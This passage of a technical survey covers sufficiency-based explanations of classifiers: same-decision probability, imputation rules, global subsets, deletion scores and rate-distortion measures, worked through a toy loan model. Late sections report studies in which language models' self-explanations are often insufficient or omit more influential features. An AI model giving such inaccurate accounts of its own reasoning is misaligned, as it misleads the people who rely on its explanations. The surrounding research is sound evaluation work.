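| Wang and colleagues, at most one feature | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Wang and colleagues, at most two | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| Wang and colleagues, at most three | 3.0 | 0.98 |
| Anchors | 2.0 | 0.98 |
| Smallest sufficient reason | 4.3 | 1 |

Guaranteeing the decision required 39% of the features on average, while 18% were enough for an average same-decision probability (SDP) of 0.95. Some of the two-feature explanations must have fallen well below 0.95, since the standard deviation was 0.08 and no SDP can exceed 1.

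Anchors did well on this dataset but not on images. Wang and colleagues trained a small decision forest to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s and explained its decisions for 50 MNIST images. They asked Anchors for a precision of 0.95, but its subsets had an average SDP of only 0.66. This is not far above what an empty subset would give, since the two digits are about equally common. Subsets of the same size from Wang and colleagues' own method averaged 0.86, and ten pixels were enough for 0.99.

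The gap between 0.95 and 0.66 arises partly because Anchors estimates precision by altering the image in its own way, whereas Wang and colleagues drew the free pixels from a distribution that imitates real digits. The lower figure shows that a user who took the 95% to apply to realistic 3s and 5s would have been wrong, but it does not show that Anchors miscalculated. The comparison with subsets of the same size is fairer because it applies one distribution to both methods, although Wang and colleagues also used that distribution in their search.

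### Weights with a probabilistic guarantee

Koriche and colleagues replace the subset with a short weighted sum to also convey the strength and direction of each feature, with a similar probabilistic guarantee. They code each feature and the classifier's decision as +1 or −1. An explanation may give non-zero weights to at most k features, and its weighted sum for x must equal the model's output for x.

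For a classifier, the relevance error of such an explanation is the probability that an input with the same weighted sum as x gets a different decision from x. If the weighted sum takes that value only when all the named features match x, the relevance error is 1 minus the SDP. For the applicant with all five features, an explanation could give features 1 and 2 a weight of ½ each. Her weighted sum is then 1, and only applicants with both features have the same sum. The lender approves all of them, so the relevance error is 0.

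Koriche and colleagues proved that minimizing the relevance error for neural networks is NPᴾᴾ-hard for weighted sums, as it is for subsets. They instead minimize the fidelity error, which is the squared difference between the weighted sum and the model's output, divided by 4 and averaged over all random inputs. In the example, applicants with both features have a sum of 1 and are approved, and applicants with neither have a sum of −1 and are refused, so the error is 0 for both groups. Applicants with exactly one of the two features have a sum of 0, which gives an error of ¼. They make up half of all applicants, so the fidelity error is ⅛.

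Koriche and colleagues proved that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error.

The parameter σ determines how closely the random inputs resemble x. Each feature keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), which is 50% at σ = 0 and about 88% at σ = 2. With k = 2, the multiplier is 4 at σ = 0 and about 1.29 at σ = 2. At σ = 0, a quarter of the random inputs match x on both features, so if all the fidelity error came from those inputs, the error among them would be four times the overall average.

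The bound ensures that relevance error is low when fidelity error is low, but the converse does not hold. At σ = 0, the bound allows a relevance error of up to 4 × ⅛ = ½ for the loan explanation. The true value is 0 because the fidelity error comes entirely from applicants to whom the explanation does not apply. At σ = 2, the fidelity error falls to about 0.05 and the bound to about 0.07, which guarantees an SDP of at least 93% under that distribution. A search that minimizes fidelity error can miss an explanation that would serve the user better.

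Koriche and colleagues compared an exact solver for finding the weights with a faster method that adjusts them step by step and keeps only the k largest. They explained neural networks' decisions for ten inputs from each of 16 datasets, with k = 5 and σ = 1. The two methods gave almost equally good explanations, but the faster method never took more than 0.15 seconds, while the solver often reached its two-minute limit on datasets with more than about 150 features.

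Koriche and colleagues compared both with LIME and with MAPLE, which fits a weighted sum to inputs that a random forest treats as similar to x. LIME's relevance error was higher than the exact solver's on 15 datasets and equal on the remaining one. The median ratio of LIME's error to the solver's was 1.3, but on one credit dataset LIME's error was 0.043 and the solver's was 0.007. LIME often had the lower fidelity error, because its weighted sum does not have to equal the model's output for x. The two differed in all 160 cases. MAPLE's sum differed from the model's output in 84% of cases, and MAPLE often used far more than five features, averaging about 600 on one dataset, so they left it out of the comparison of relevance errors.

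LIME was not designed to minimize relevance error, so its higher error is not very surprising. The absolute figures may matter more to users. Eight of the sixteen datasets were classification tasks, and the exact solver's average relevance error was below 0.05 on only one of them and about 0.2 on two. Five features were therefore often too few for a 95% guarantee, even with a method designed to minimize that error and random inputs that resembled x more than coin flips would.

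### Subsets for the whole model

All the explanations so far concern a single decision. A global subset names the features that matter for a model's decisions in general. Its value is the average SDP over all inputs, or

E_x[ Pr_z( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ].

The global SDP of a feature subset S is the probability that two random inputs get the same decision if they agree on S. In the loan model, the lender approves 13/16 of applicants who have feature 1 and 3/16 of those who lack it. In either group, two random applicants get the same decision with probability (13/16)² + (3/16)², so the global SDP of feature 1 is about 70%.

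Adding feature 3 creates four groups. The lender approves everyone with both features and refuses everyone with neither. In each of the other two groups, decisions split 5 to 3, so two random members get the same decision 53% of the time. The global SDP rises to 77%, even though the same addition lowered the SDP for the applicant without feature 3. Bassan and colleagues proved that the global SDP never falls when a subset gains a feature, for any model or distribution. Dividing a group can leave some of the new groups more mixed than the original, but it cannot make them more mixed on average.

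The deletion algorithm therefore works again. Bassan and colleagues showed that it finds a minimal global subset in polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. It also does so for any model that is quick to run, including a neural network, if the inputs come from a fixed dataset. Finding a minimal subset for a single decision remains hard in both cases.

They also proved that, with independent features, the benefit of adding a given feature never shrinks as the subset grows. In the loan model, feature 3 adds 7 percentage points to the empty subset but 14 points to {1, 2}. Bassan and colleagues use this property to limit how much larger than the smallest possible subset a greedy algorithm's subset can be on a fixed dataset. The greedy algorithm keeps adding the most helpful feature. No such limit exists for single decisions unless P = NP.

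A greedy algorithm can also choose poorly when a feature's benefit grows as others are added, because some features are useful only in combination. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) constructed models in which one feature helps a little by itself, while several others help only if the subset includes all of them. The greedy algorithm usually chose the feature that helps by itself and then stopped, because no single addition improved the result.

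Their own method relies on an identity for independent features. Approval counts as +1 and refusal as −1, and S divides the inputs into groups, each with an average decision. If W is the average of the squares of these group averages, the global SDP is (1 + W)/2. For feature 1, the group averages are 5/8 and −5/8, so W is 25/64 and the SDP is again about 70%. W is also a sum of separate contributions from single features, pairs and larger combinations. The method queries the model to find the large contributions, discards features that play little part in them, and tries every allowed subset of the rest. With high probability, the result is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible subset of size k.

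On the constructed models, the method found the right combination in all 40 runs. Its advantage over the greedy algorithm was smaller on neural networks trained on nine real datasets, where it reached the exact optimum in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy algorithm did so in 211. On the five datasets that Koriche and Bounia report in most detail, the greedy algorithm's error was at most 0.018 above the optimum. The greedy algorithm took a fraction of a second, while the new method needed between 4 and 41 minutes to choose five features. The greedy algorithm may be good enough unless a model has strong interactions between features.

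Global subsets are less informative about any one person. For a neural network trained on German credit records, the best three features were the absence of a checking account, a loan term above 18 months and savings below 100. Their global SDP was about 75%, and the best five features raised it only to 78%. A global SDP of 75% could mean that the subset keeps the decision with roughly 75% probability for everyone, or that it guarantees the decision for half the people and keeps it with only 50% probability for the rest.

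In the loan model, features 1 and 3 have a global SDP of 77%, but this average covers large differences between applicants. The lender refuses an applicant who has only features 1 and 4. Among applicants who match her on features 1 and 3, only 3 in 8 are also refused, so most people who fit the explanation of her refusal would get a loan. A subset with a low average can also explain one applicant's decision well. Koriche and Bounia describe an applicant whose income is so low that it almost settles the refusal by itself, even though income alone may be a poor guide to the model's decisions about everyone else.

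## How the values of the other features are filled in

A classifier needs a value for every feature, so testing a subset requires a rule for filling in the free features, called the imputation rule. In the loan examples, the rule sets each free feature by a coin flip, which gives feature 1 a same-decision probability of 13/16. A different rule could give a different probability, so whether feature 1 preserves the approval depends on the rule chosen.

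Suppose that half of the lender's applicants have both feature 1 and feature 2, the other half have neither, and features 3, 4 and 5 are still independent coin flips. Every feature then has an average value of 0.5. Four common rules give these results for feature 1 alone:

| Values of features 2 to 5 | Result |
|---|---|
| All 0 | Refusal, with a score of −1.5 |
| All 0.5, the average | Approval, with a score of 2.0 |
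| Independent random draws | Approval in 13 of 16 combinations |
| Draws from real applicants who have feature 1 | Approval every time |

The last rule always leads to approval because every real applicant with feature 1 also has feature 2, and the two weights add up to 7. All four calculations are correct, but they measure different properties of the model.

### What it means to remove a feature

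*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods in terms of three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarize the results. The choices are independent, so two methods can differ only in how they fill in the removed features. For example, Occlusion and PredDiff both measure how the prediction changes when features are removed, but Occlusion sets those features to zero, while PredDiff averages over plausible values.

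Once a feature is removed, its old value should no longer affect the result. Covert and colleagues point out that two popular rules don't meet this requirement. Blurring part of an image leaves large objects such as mountains visible. LIME's rule for tabular data replaces a removed category with a different one, which for a yes/no feature means the opposite value. Suppose the subset contains only feature 1. For the loan applicant who has all five features, this rule sets the other four to 0 and her score is −1.5. For an applicant who has only feature 1, it sets the other four to 1 and the score is 5.5. The two applicants get opposite decisions even though they have the same value for feature 1.

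The main rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Does the decision hold for one chosen stand-in? | The answer depends on the stand-in |
| Independent draws | How often does it hold if the free features are unrelated to the subset? | Some combinations never occur |
| Conditional draws | How often does it hold among real cases that match the subset? | Unused features can get credit |
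| Generated infill | Does it hold when a generative model completes the input? | The answer depends on that model |
| Deletion of words | Does it hold for the named words alone? | Fragments differ from ordinary text |
| Retraining | Can a model learn the task from these features? | The answer describes a new model |

A fixed baseline is easy to use, but the choice of baseline can determine the result in advance. If every free feature in the loan model is set to 0, an applicant with no fixed features scores −5.5 and is refused. The empty subset therefore preserves every refusal, and refused applicants would learn nothing from a smallest subset. If every free feature is set to 1, the same is true of approvals.

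Independent draws can be joint or separate. KernelSHAP, a common method for estimating Shapley values, draws all the free values together from the data, while Quantitative Input Influence draws each feature separately. When only feature 3 is fixed, separate draws lead to approval 11 times in 16. Joint draws do so only half the time, because they include both features 1 and 2 or neither. Both methods can still combine the subset with values that never occur with it. When only feature 1 is fixed, all three refusals involve applicants who have feature 1 but not feature 2, and no such applicants exist.

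Conditional draws avoid this problem, and Covert and colleagues argue that they are the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. They are hard to compute because a dataset may contain few cases that match on several features. They can also give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose a second lender uses weights 7, 0, 2, 1 and 1 with the same threshold. It never uses feature 2, but it makes the same decision as the first lender about every real applicant. With conditional draws, feature 2 alone guarantees approval, because everyone who has it also has feature 1. With independent draws, it leads to approval half the time, the same as when no features are fixed. Conditional draws are therefore better for finding out what happens to real applicants, and independent draws are better for finding out which inputs the model uses.

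Generated infill is meant to approximate conditional draws. FIDO-CA, for example, fills in the missing parts of an image with a generative model. If only an ear is kept and the model generates the rest of a dog, the classifier may recognize the dog mainly from what the model added.

Retraining avoids made-up values by fitting a separate model to each subset. But a model trained on feature 2 alone would predict both lenders' decisions perfectly, even though one lender ignores that feature. A compromise, used by the methods L2X and REAL-X, is to train one substitute model to reproduce the original model's outputs when features are missing. The substitute can learn to handle missing values, but the quality of an explanation based on it is limited by how well it imitates the original.

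The rules also differ in how many model runs they require. Testing a subset against a fixed baseline takes one run. Methods such as LIME run the model on many randomly masked copies of the input and infer which features matter. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, proved a lower bound on the number of runs needed. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose 5 features from 50, so identifying the right five takes about 21 bits of information. If each run supplies at most 0.1 bits, no method can reliably find them in fewer than about 210 runs.

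### Deletion scores for text

Words have no obvious neutral value, so researchers often delete the ones outside the subset. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They also proposed two scores for whether a model relied on the passages it names. Let p(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its predicted class for the full text, p(S) the probability for the named words alone, and p(F) the probability for the text without them. Then

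sufficiency = p(x) − p(S),

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(F).

For example, a model might assign a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive when given the full text, 0.90 when given only the named words and 0.55 when given only the rest. The sufficiency score is 0.05 and the comprehensiveness score is 0.40. A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, because the named words alone give nearly the same probability as the full text, and a high comprehensiveness score, because little evidence remains without them.

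Neither score measures whether the decision stayed the same. With two classes, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.52 to 0.48 reverses the decision but gives a sufficiency score of 0.04, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.60 preserves the decision and gives 0.39.

The scores also depend on how many words the explanation names. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) follows DeYoung and colleagues and averages the scores over several explanation sizes, from the top 1% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the top 50%. Average text length in the seven datasets ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens, so the top 5% can be less than one token or more than 200.

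*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes a normalized version that adjusts for the model's output on a blank input. It first computes 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(S)), which is 0.95 for the film review. If the model's probability for a blank text is 0.50, the same formula gives 0.55 for that text. The normalized score is then (0.95 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55), or about 0.89, and higher scores are now better.

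The same paper introduced "soft" sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the soft scores mask some of those numbers according to the token's importance instead of deleting whole tokens. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) uses these scores alongside the originals because deleting whole tokens can produce inputs unlike ordinary text. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides both kinds of score by the result for a random baseline, so a value above 1 means better than chance.

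With soft scores, a method that assigns high importance to most words hides less of the text, which can improve its score even if it ranks the words badly. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) therefore compares methods only after adjusting them to keep the same expected share of the words.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Deleting words or blacking out pixels can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and others raised this problem in 2019, and Hase and others developed it for text in 2021. If a model's confidence drops when half a sentence is missing, the missing words may have supported the decision, or the broken grammar may have caused the drop. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call this shift away from the training data a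 major concern for tests that alter the input without retraining the model.

This problem is worse with language models. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that removing a comma can change a model's output, and that the same input can produce different outputs across runs. If the answer changes after words are deleted, that alone is therefore weak evidence that those words mattered.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, show how much the choice of rule can matter. They tested subsets produced by three methods for MNIST images, using three rules for the pixels outside the subset. The first rule changed those pixels slightly, by up to 0.12 in the worst direction an attack could find, the second gave them random values, and the third made them black. The table gives the percentage of images for which the decision stayed the same.

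| Method | Pixels in subset | Small changes | Random values | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% | 97.5% | 91.1% | 16.1% |
| Sufficient input subsets | 2.4% | 98.1% | 90.7% | 46.1% |
| Gradient search | 40.4% | 97.6% | 94.1% | 16.7% |

When the other pixels were set to black, the normal background colour of these images, the network kept its decision for only one image in six, even with 40% of the pixels fixed. The high figures for small changes are weak evidence that the fixed pixels matter, because a network may keep its decision under such changes with no pixels fixed.

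The rule for filling in the other features can also change how methods compare. On film reviews, the subsets from Carter and colleagues' method preserved 97.9% of decisions when a special mask token replaced the other words, and those from Anchors preserved 39.6%. When random words replaced the other words, both methods preserved about 89%. Carter and colleagues' subsets contained about twenty times as many words, so the similar rates do not mean that the two methods did equally well.

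One reply to the objection is to use more realistic values. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to reconstruct the hidden parts of an image. This makes the test images more natural, but the result then depends on the diffusion model as well as the classifier.

Another reply is to train the model on masked inputs. BERT, an older language model, was already trained with the mask token because its task was to predict hidden words. Researchers can also hide random features while training a classifier. Bassan and colleagues object that it is unclear which features to hide or how many, and that hiding an important one may make the model less accurate.

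Unusual inputs also matter for some purposes, since a test on typical inputs could miss a rare combination that reverses a safety-critical decision.

### Counting only possible inputs

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, study how to limit sufficient reasons to inputs that can occur. Let C be a set of constraints on the features. A subset S is a sufficient reason under C if

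f(z) = f(x) for every z that satisfies C and has z_S = x_S.

In the loan example, the constraint is that features 1 and 2 are either both present or both absent, so feature 1 alone is a sufficient reason for approval. Unlike a probability, this guarantee does not depend on how common each type of applicant is. However, leaving out a constraint can make the explanation longer than necessary.

Constraints can also create misleading explanations. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a classifier that returns 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "she is pregnant" and "she is a woman" are both sufficient reasons. The first is redundant because only women can be pregnant in their example, so the second already covers everyone who is pregnant. In another example, the classifier reads only one feature, but the constraints tie it to all the others. If that feature is feature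 11, which is present exactly when at least five of the other ten are, then a decision about someone with all eleven has 252 minimal reasons that don't mention feature 11.

To solve this, they reject a reason if another sufficient reason applies to all the same inputs and at least one more. This removes the pregnancy explanation and all 252 reasons that omit feature 11.

A definition based only on possible inputs cannot separate two features that always occur together, because they cover exactly the same inputs. In the loan example, features 1 and 2 each cover the same eight applicants, so both remain as reasons. The same is true for the second lender, even though its model ignores feature 2.

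Cooper and Amgoud also show that finding these explanations is much harder than finding ordinary sufficient reasons. Checking only a sample of possible inputs, such as a dataset, greatly reduces the work. But a reason that holds throughout the sample may fail for an applicant outside it, and explanations of different decisions may no longer be consistent with one another.

### Networks trained to name sufficient subsets

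Bassan and colleagues build the imputation rule into training. Their network returns a class and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the subset. During training, the network runs a second time with the subset fixed and the other features filled in by the chosen rule. It learns to predict the correct class, to make the same decision in both runs, and to keep the subset small.

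Separate networks were trained for different rules for filling in the other features. "Decisions kept" is the share of test cases in which the classifier's decision stayed the same when those features were filled in using the rule from training.

| Data | Free features | Subset size | Decisions kept | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Small changes | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15% |
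| MNIST digits | Random values | 0.65% | 99.1% | +0.36% |
| MNIST digits | Black | 23.7% | 96.5% | −1.26% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | Small changes | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet photos | Small changes | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | Mask token | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89% |
| IMDB film reviews | Random words | 49.7% | 95.7% | −0.87% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Mask token | 39.0% | 95.9% | −0.32% |
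| SNLI sentence pairs | Random words | 53.7% | 95.4% | −0.61% |

The networks produce these subsets almost instantly, whereas Anchors took about two minutes for each ImageNet photo. The gain in reliability was largest on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On SNLI, subsets from Anchors and from the method of Carter and colleagues preserved at most half of the decisions of ordinary networks.

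The subset size depends heavily on how the other features are filled in. On MNIST, the network trained with random values needed about 5 of the 784 pixels, and the one trained with black pixels needed about 186. Five pixels can hardly show a digit, so the network may have learned to encode its decision in which pixels it selects, a problem discussed in a later section. The figures for small changes are also hard to interpret, because training against such changes can make the whole network more stable, and the decision might then survive them even if the subset were not held fixed.

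This approach cannot explain a model already in use, because the training produces a new one. It also takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, and on ImageNet it made the network noticeably less accurate.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, which may not correspond to any fixed set of input features. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) extends sufficiency to such explanations by considering other inputs that could have the same explanation, rather than other inputs with the same selected features. If the explanation is sufficient, a reader should learn as much about the model's output from it as from the original input.

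They proved that if the output is not constant given an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. In the loan model, for example, feature 1 fixes the decision when features 1 and 2 always occur together, but not when they are independent. Only an explanation that fixes the output for every matching input avoids this dependence on the distribution. For feature subsets, such an explanation is a sufficient reason.

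Someone therefore has to choose a distribution, and Nguyen and colleagues use the language model itself to supply it. Their measure, SCSuff (self-consistent sufficiency), first prompts the model for an answer and an explanation. The model then generates alternative inputs that fit the explanation and answers the original question about each of them. The score compares these answers with the original one. For example, if the model's explanation for a fraud warning is the size of the payment, it should also flag the other large payments it generates.

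Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient, even though each model had written its own test cases. Scores were only weakly related to the model's size, its accuracy or the uncertainty of its outputs. The model's internal state at the last token predicted the highest and lowest scores, which might help developers detect poor explanations. Because the model writes the alternatives, a low score could result from unsuitable test cases rather than a bad explanation. A high score means only that the explanation fits cases the model can generate, which may differ from real inputs.

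By contrast, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds a strong correlation (0.87) between model size and how often a model's self-explanation leads to a small edit that changes the model's own prediction. The two results are compatible, because a model may get better at finding words that can reverse a decision (a "why not?" task) without getting better at naming enough evidence to determine it.

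Some researchers use "sufficient" in another sense. *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) shortens models' explanations of science questions and gives them to a second, smaller model to assess. This tests whether an explanation contains enough information for another model, not whether it accounts for the first model's answer.

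### Testing the features that language models cite

When a language model names specific input fields, researchers can test each one directly. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) did this in *Necessary or Sufficient?* with eight models: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort, counted as four models. In one task, the models matched each of 100 invented clients, described by 18 features, with one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, they rated the risk of 100 prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined a harmless request with three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice or an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards. For each decision, the models had to name, in order, the three features that influenced it most.

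To measure necessity, the researchers changed one feature and counted how often the decision changed in three trials. They replaced a client's feature with the valid value most different from the original, and deleted a risky passage from a prompt. To measure sufficiency, they kept one feature and counted how often the original decision returned. They replaced the client's other 17 features with "[UNKNOWN]" and deleted the other risky passages, but kept the list of advisors and the harmless request.

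The table compares the models' explanations with these measurements. A correlation of 1 means the order in which a model named the features matched their measured influence, and 0 means no relationship. A stronger omitted feature is one that scored higher than the weakest feature the model named.

| Average over the eight models | Choosing an advisor | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
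| Correlation with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Stronger feature omitted, by necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Stronger feature omitted, by sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The explanations were therefore informative but often left out something more influential. There were fewer chances for this with prompts, because at most one risky passage could go unnamed. In the advisor task, each client had 15 unnamed features and each feature had only three trials, so an unnamed feature could outscore a named one by luck. But luck alone is unlikely to explain why the best omitted feature restored the original choice 49% of the time on average, more often than the features in any of the three named positions.

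More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose features. The share of answers that omitted a more sufficient feature fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at high effort in the advisor task, and from 25% to 3% in the prompt task. The order of the named features did not improve as steadily. Models also tended to cite the most alarming risks. They named attempts to bypass safeguards most often, although harmful requests had more effect on their ratings.

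The imputation rule affected these results too. In the prompt task, replacing the first-named passage with one from a contrasting risk category changed the rating 71% of the time, while replacing it with another passage of the same kind changed the rating only 31% of the time. Both figures measure how necessary the passage was, but the first measures the necessity of its risk type and the second mostly that of its wording.

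Pawar and colleagues tested sufficiency one feature at a time, so they did not measure whether the three named features were sufficient together. Three features could be sufficient together even if each fails the test separately. In the loan model, for example, with the free features set to 0, neither feature 1 nor feature 3 preserves the approval alone, but the two together do.

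## Whether the score and its margin are kept as well as the decision

Features 1 and 2 guarantee the loan applicant's approval, and so do features 1 and 3. Both pairs have a same-decision probability (SDP) of 1, so SDP doesn't distinguish between them. But the pairs allow different scores. An applicant with only features 1 and 2 scores 1.5, and one with only features 1 and 3 scores 0.5, while the applicant with all five features scores 5.5.

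Many classifiers turn the score into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which gives 50% at a score of 0. The applicant's approval has a confidence of 99.6%, but features 1 and 2 guarantee only 82%, and features 1 and 3 only 62%. Someone who reads that features 1 and 3 explain a 99.6% approval could easily think that the lender is almost certain about everyone who has them. Wang and colleagues point out that SDP does not distinguish a score just above the threshold from a very high one. Doctors, for example, care more about how likely a patient is to have cancer than about a yes or no.

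### Lowest score, expected score and squared change

Three measures take the score into account. Let s(x) be the score of the input being explained, and let z range over the inputs that match x on S. Then

lowest score = min s(z),

expected score = E[ s(z) ],

expected squared change = E[ (s(x) − s(z))² ].

For a refusal, the worst case is the highest score instead of the lowest. Calculating the expected score and the squared change also requires a distribution for the free features, which are again set by coin flips here.

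| Subset | SDP | Lowest score | Expected score | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 81% | −1.5 | 2.0 | 16 |
| {2, 4, 5} | 75% | −0.5 | 2.5 | 14 |
| {2, 3, 4} | 100% | 0.5 | 3.0 | 10.5 |
| {1, 3} | 100% | 0.5 | 3.0 | 9 |
| {1, 2} | 100% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

The squared change is the squared difference between the applicant's score and the expected score, plus the variance of the scores around that expected score. For feature 1 alone, the squared difference is 3.5², or 12.25. Each free feature adds a quarter of its squared weight to the variance, and these contributions add up to 3.75, so the total is 16. The subsets {1, 3} and {2, 3, 4} have the same lowest score and the same expected score, but {2, 3, 4} has a larger squared change because it leaves the heaviest feature free, which makes the scores vary more.

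The first two rows show that a subset can do better on the score measures and still have more reversals. The subset {2, 4, 5} does better than {1} on all three measures, but the lender refuses a quarter of the applicants who match {2, 4, 5}, compared with 3 in 16 of those who match {1}.

The expected score can also equal an applicant's own score while individual scores vary widely. The applicant who lacks only feature 3 scores 3.5, and the expected score of {1, 2} is also 3.5, but applicants who match her on those two features score anywhere from 1.5 to 5.5. Her expected squared change is 1.5, all of it variance. Three of the eight matching combinations score higher than she does, and they add as much to this change as the three that score lower. Penalizing the higher scores makes sense if the explanation is supposed to account for her exact score, but not if she only wants to know how safe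 the approval is.

### What an expected score implies about the decision

Wang and colleagues proved that a high expected score guarantees a minimum SDP. Let EP be the expected score (they call it the expected prediction), T the threshold, and U the highest score that the subset allows. For an approval,

SDP > (EP − T)/(U − T).

To see why, let p be the SDP. The score is at least T with probability p and below T otherwise, and it never exceeds U. The average score is therefore at most pU + (1 − p)T = T + p(U − T). Subtracting T and dividing by U − T gives the bound. The inequality is strict unless every matching input scores exactly U, in which case both sides equal 1.

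For feature 1 alone, the bound is 2/5.5, or about 0.36, while the true SDP is 0.81. For {1, 2}, the bound is about 0.64, while the true SDP is 1 because that pair guarantees approval. The bound is loose because it is derived by giving every approval the highest possible score and every refusal a score just below the threshold. It is nearly exact when the actual scores are close to those values. For example, if a model scored 5.5 in 40% of cases and −0.01 in the rest, the bound would be 0.399 and the SDP 0.4.

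The bound can also be much looser than in the loan model. In the 1,000-feature example from Subercaseaux and colleagues, fixing the first feature alone almost always keeps the decision. The expected score is then 249.5 above the threshold and the highest is 749 above, so the bound guarantees only a one-third probability of keeping the decision. The lowest score is 250 below the threshold, so the worst case may be very different from a typical one.

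The same proof works for confidences, with a threshold of 50%. Feature 1 alone has an average confidence of 77%, which gives a bound of 0.54, up from 0.36. For {1, 2} the bound rises from 0.64 to 0.90. The sigmoid function flattens high scores, so most approvals have confidences close to the maximum, as the proof assumes.

Wang and colleagues choose subsets by expected score partly because it can be much easier to compute than SDP. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so for the loan model a program only has to add half the weight of each free feature. To find the exact SDP, it must count the combinations of those features whose scores exceed the threshold. Subercaseaux and colleagues note that this is #P-hard even for linear models, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Averaging each term separately also works for the decision forests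 that Wang and colleagues used, whose score is a sum over trees, if the feature distribution lets a program average each tree efficiently.

The shortcut applies to the raw score but not to the confidence, because the sigmoid is not linear. Wang and colleagues approximated the average confidence by applying the sigmoid to the average score. For feature 1 alone, this gives 88% instead of the true 77%. A bound based on this approximation is only an estimate. For example, a model that scores 10 in 60% of cases and −1 in the rest has an average score of 5.6. This gives an approximate confidence of 99.6% and a bound of 0.99, but the true SDP is 0.6.

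### Rate-distortion explanations

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, made the squared change the definition of a good explanation. They borrowed the idea from data compression, where a shorter description of a signal (a lower "rate") usually means a larger error ("distortion") when someone reconstructs it. Here the subset is the short description, and the distortion is half the expected squared change:

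D(S) = E[ ½ (s(x) − s(z))² ].

In the loan model, the distortion D is 8 for {1}, 2.75 for {1, 2} and 4.5 for {1, 3}. The user sets a limit on D and looks for the smallest subset that stays within it. A limit of 8 allows feature 1 alone, while a limit of 5 requires two features.

SDP is a special case of this measure. If the model's output is only 0 or 1, the squared change is 1 when the decision changes and 0 when it doesn't, so D(S) = (1 − SDP)/2. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) uses the same connection to cover classification and numerical prediction with one definition. Its relevance error divides the squared change by 4 because its classifiers return −1 or +1. For a model that sets interest rates, this error measures how far matching borrowers' rates are from the rate being explained. A borrower at 12% instead of 8% would contribute 0.04²/4, or 0.0004.

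Macdonald and colleagues could not search all subsets of an image's pixels, so they gave each pixel a relevance between 0 and 1. A pixel with a relevance of 1 keeps its value, one with a relevance of 0 becomes random noise, and one in between is a mix of the two. They adjust the relevances to minimize the distortion plus a penalty on the sum of the relevances. To estimate the distortion quickly, they assume that the values in each layer of the network are normally distributed and compute only their means and variances.

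To compare their method with others, they started from random images and restored the original pixels of 50 handwritten digits and 50 photographs in order of relevance. On the digits, distortion fell fastest with their method. On the photographs, their method did best while few pixels had been restored, but other methods did better later. The test measures distortion, which their method minimizes, so the result mainly shows that the approximations work.

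The choice of score also matters when there are more than two classes or each class has its own score. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, distinguish the raw score of the predicted class from its probability, which the softmax function computes from the scores of all the classes. Adding the same number to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged but counts as distortion if distortion is measured on the raw score.

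The opposite error, in which the score stays the same but the decision changes, is more serious. Suppose a network gives "dog" a raw score of 5 and "cat" 2, and changing the free pixels raises "cat" to 6 but leaves "dog" at 5. The distortion in the raw score for "dog" is 0, although the decision is now "cat". The probability of "dog" falls from 95% to 27%, so a measure based on probabilities would detect the change. Macdonald and colleagues used the raw score of the predicted class in their image experiments.

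### Explanations that guarantee a confidence

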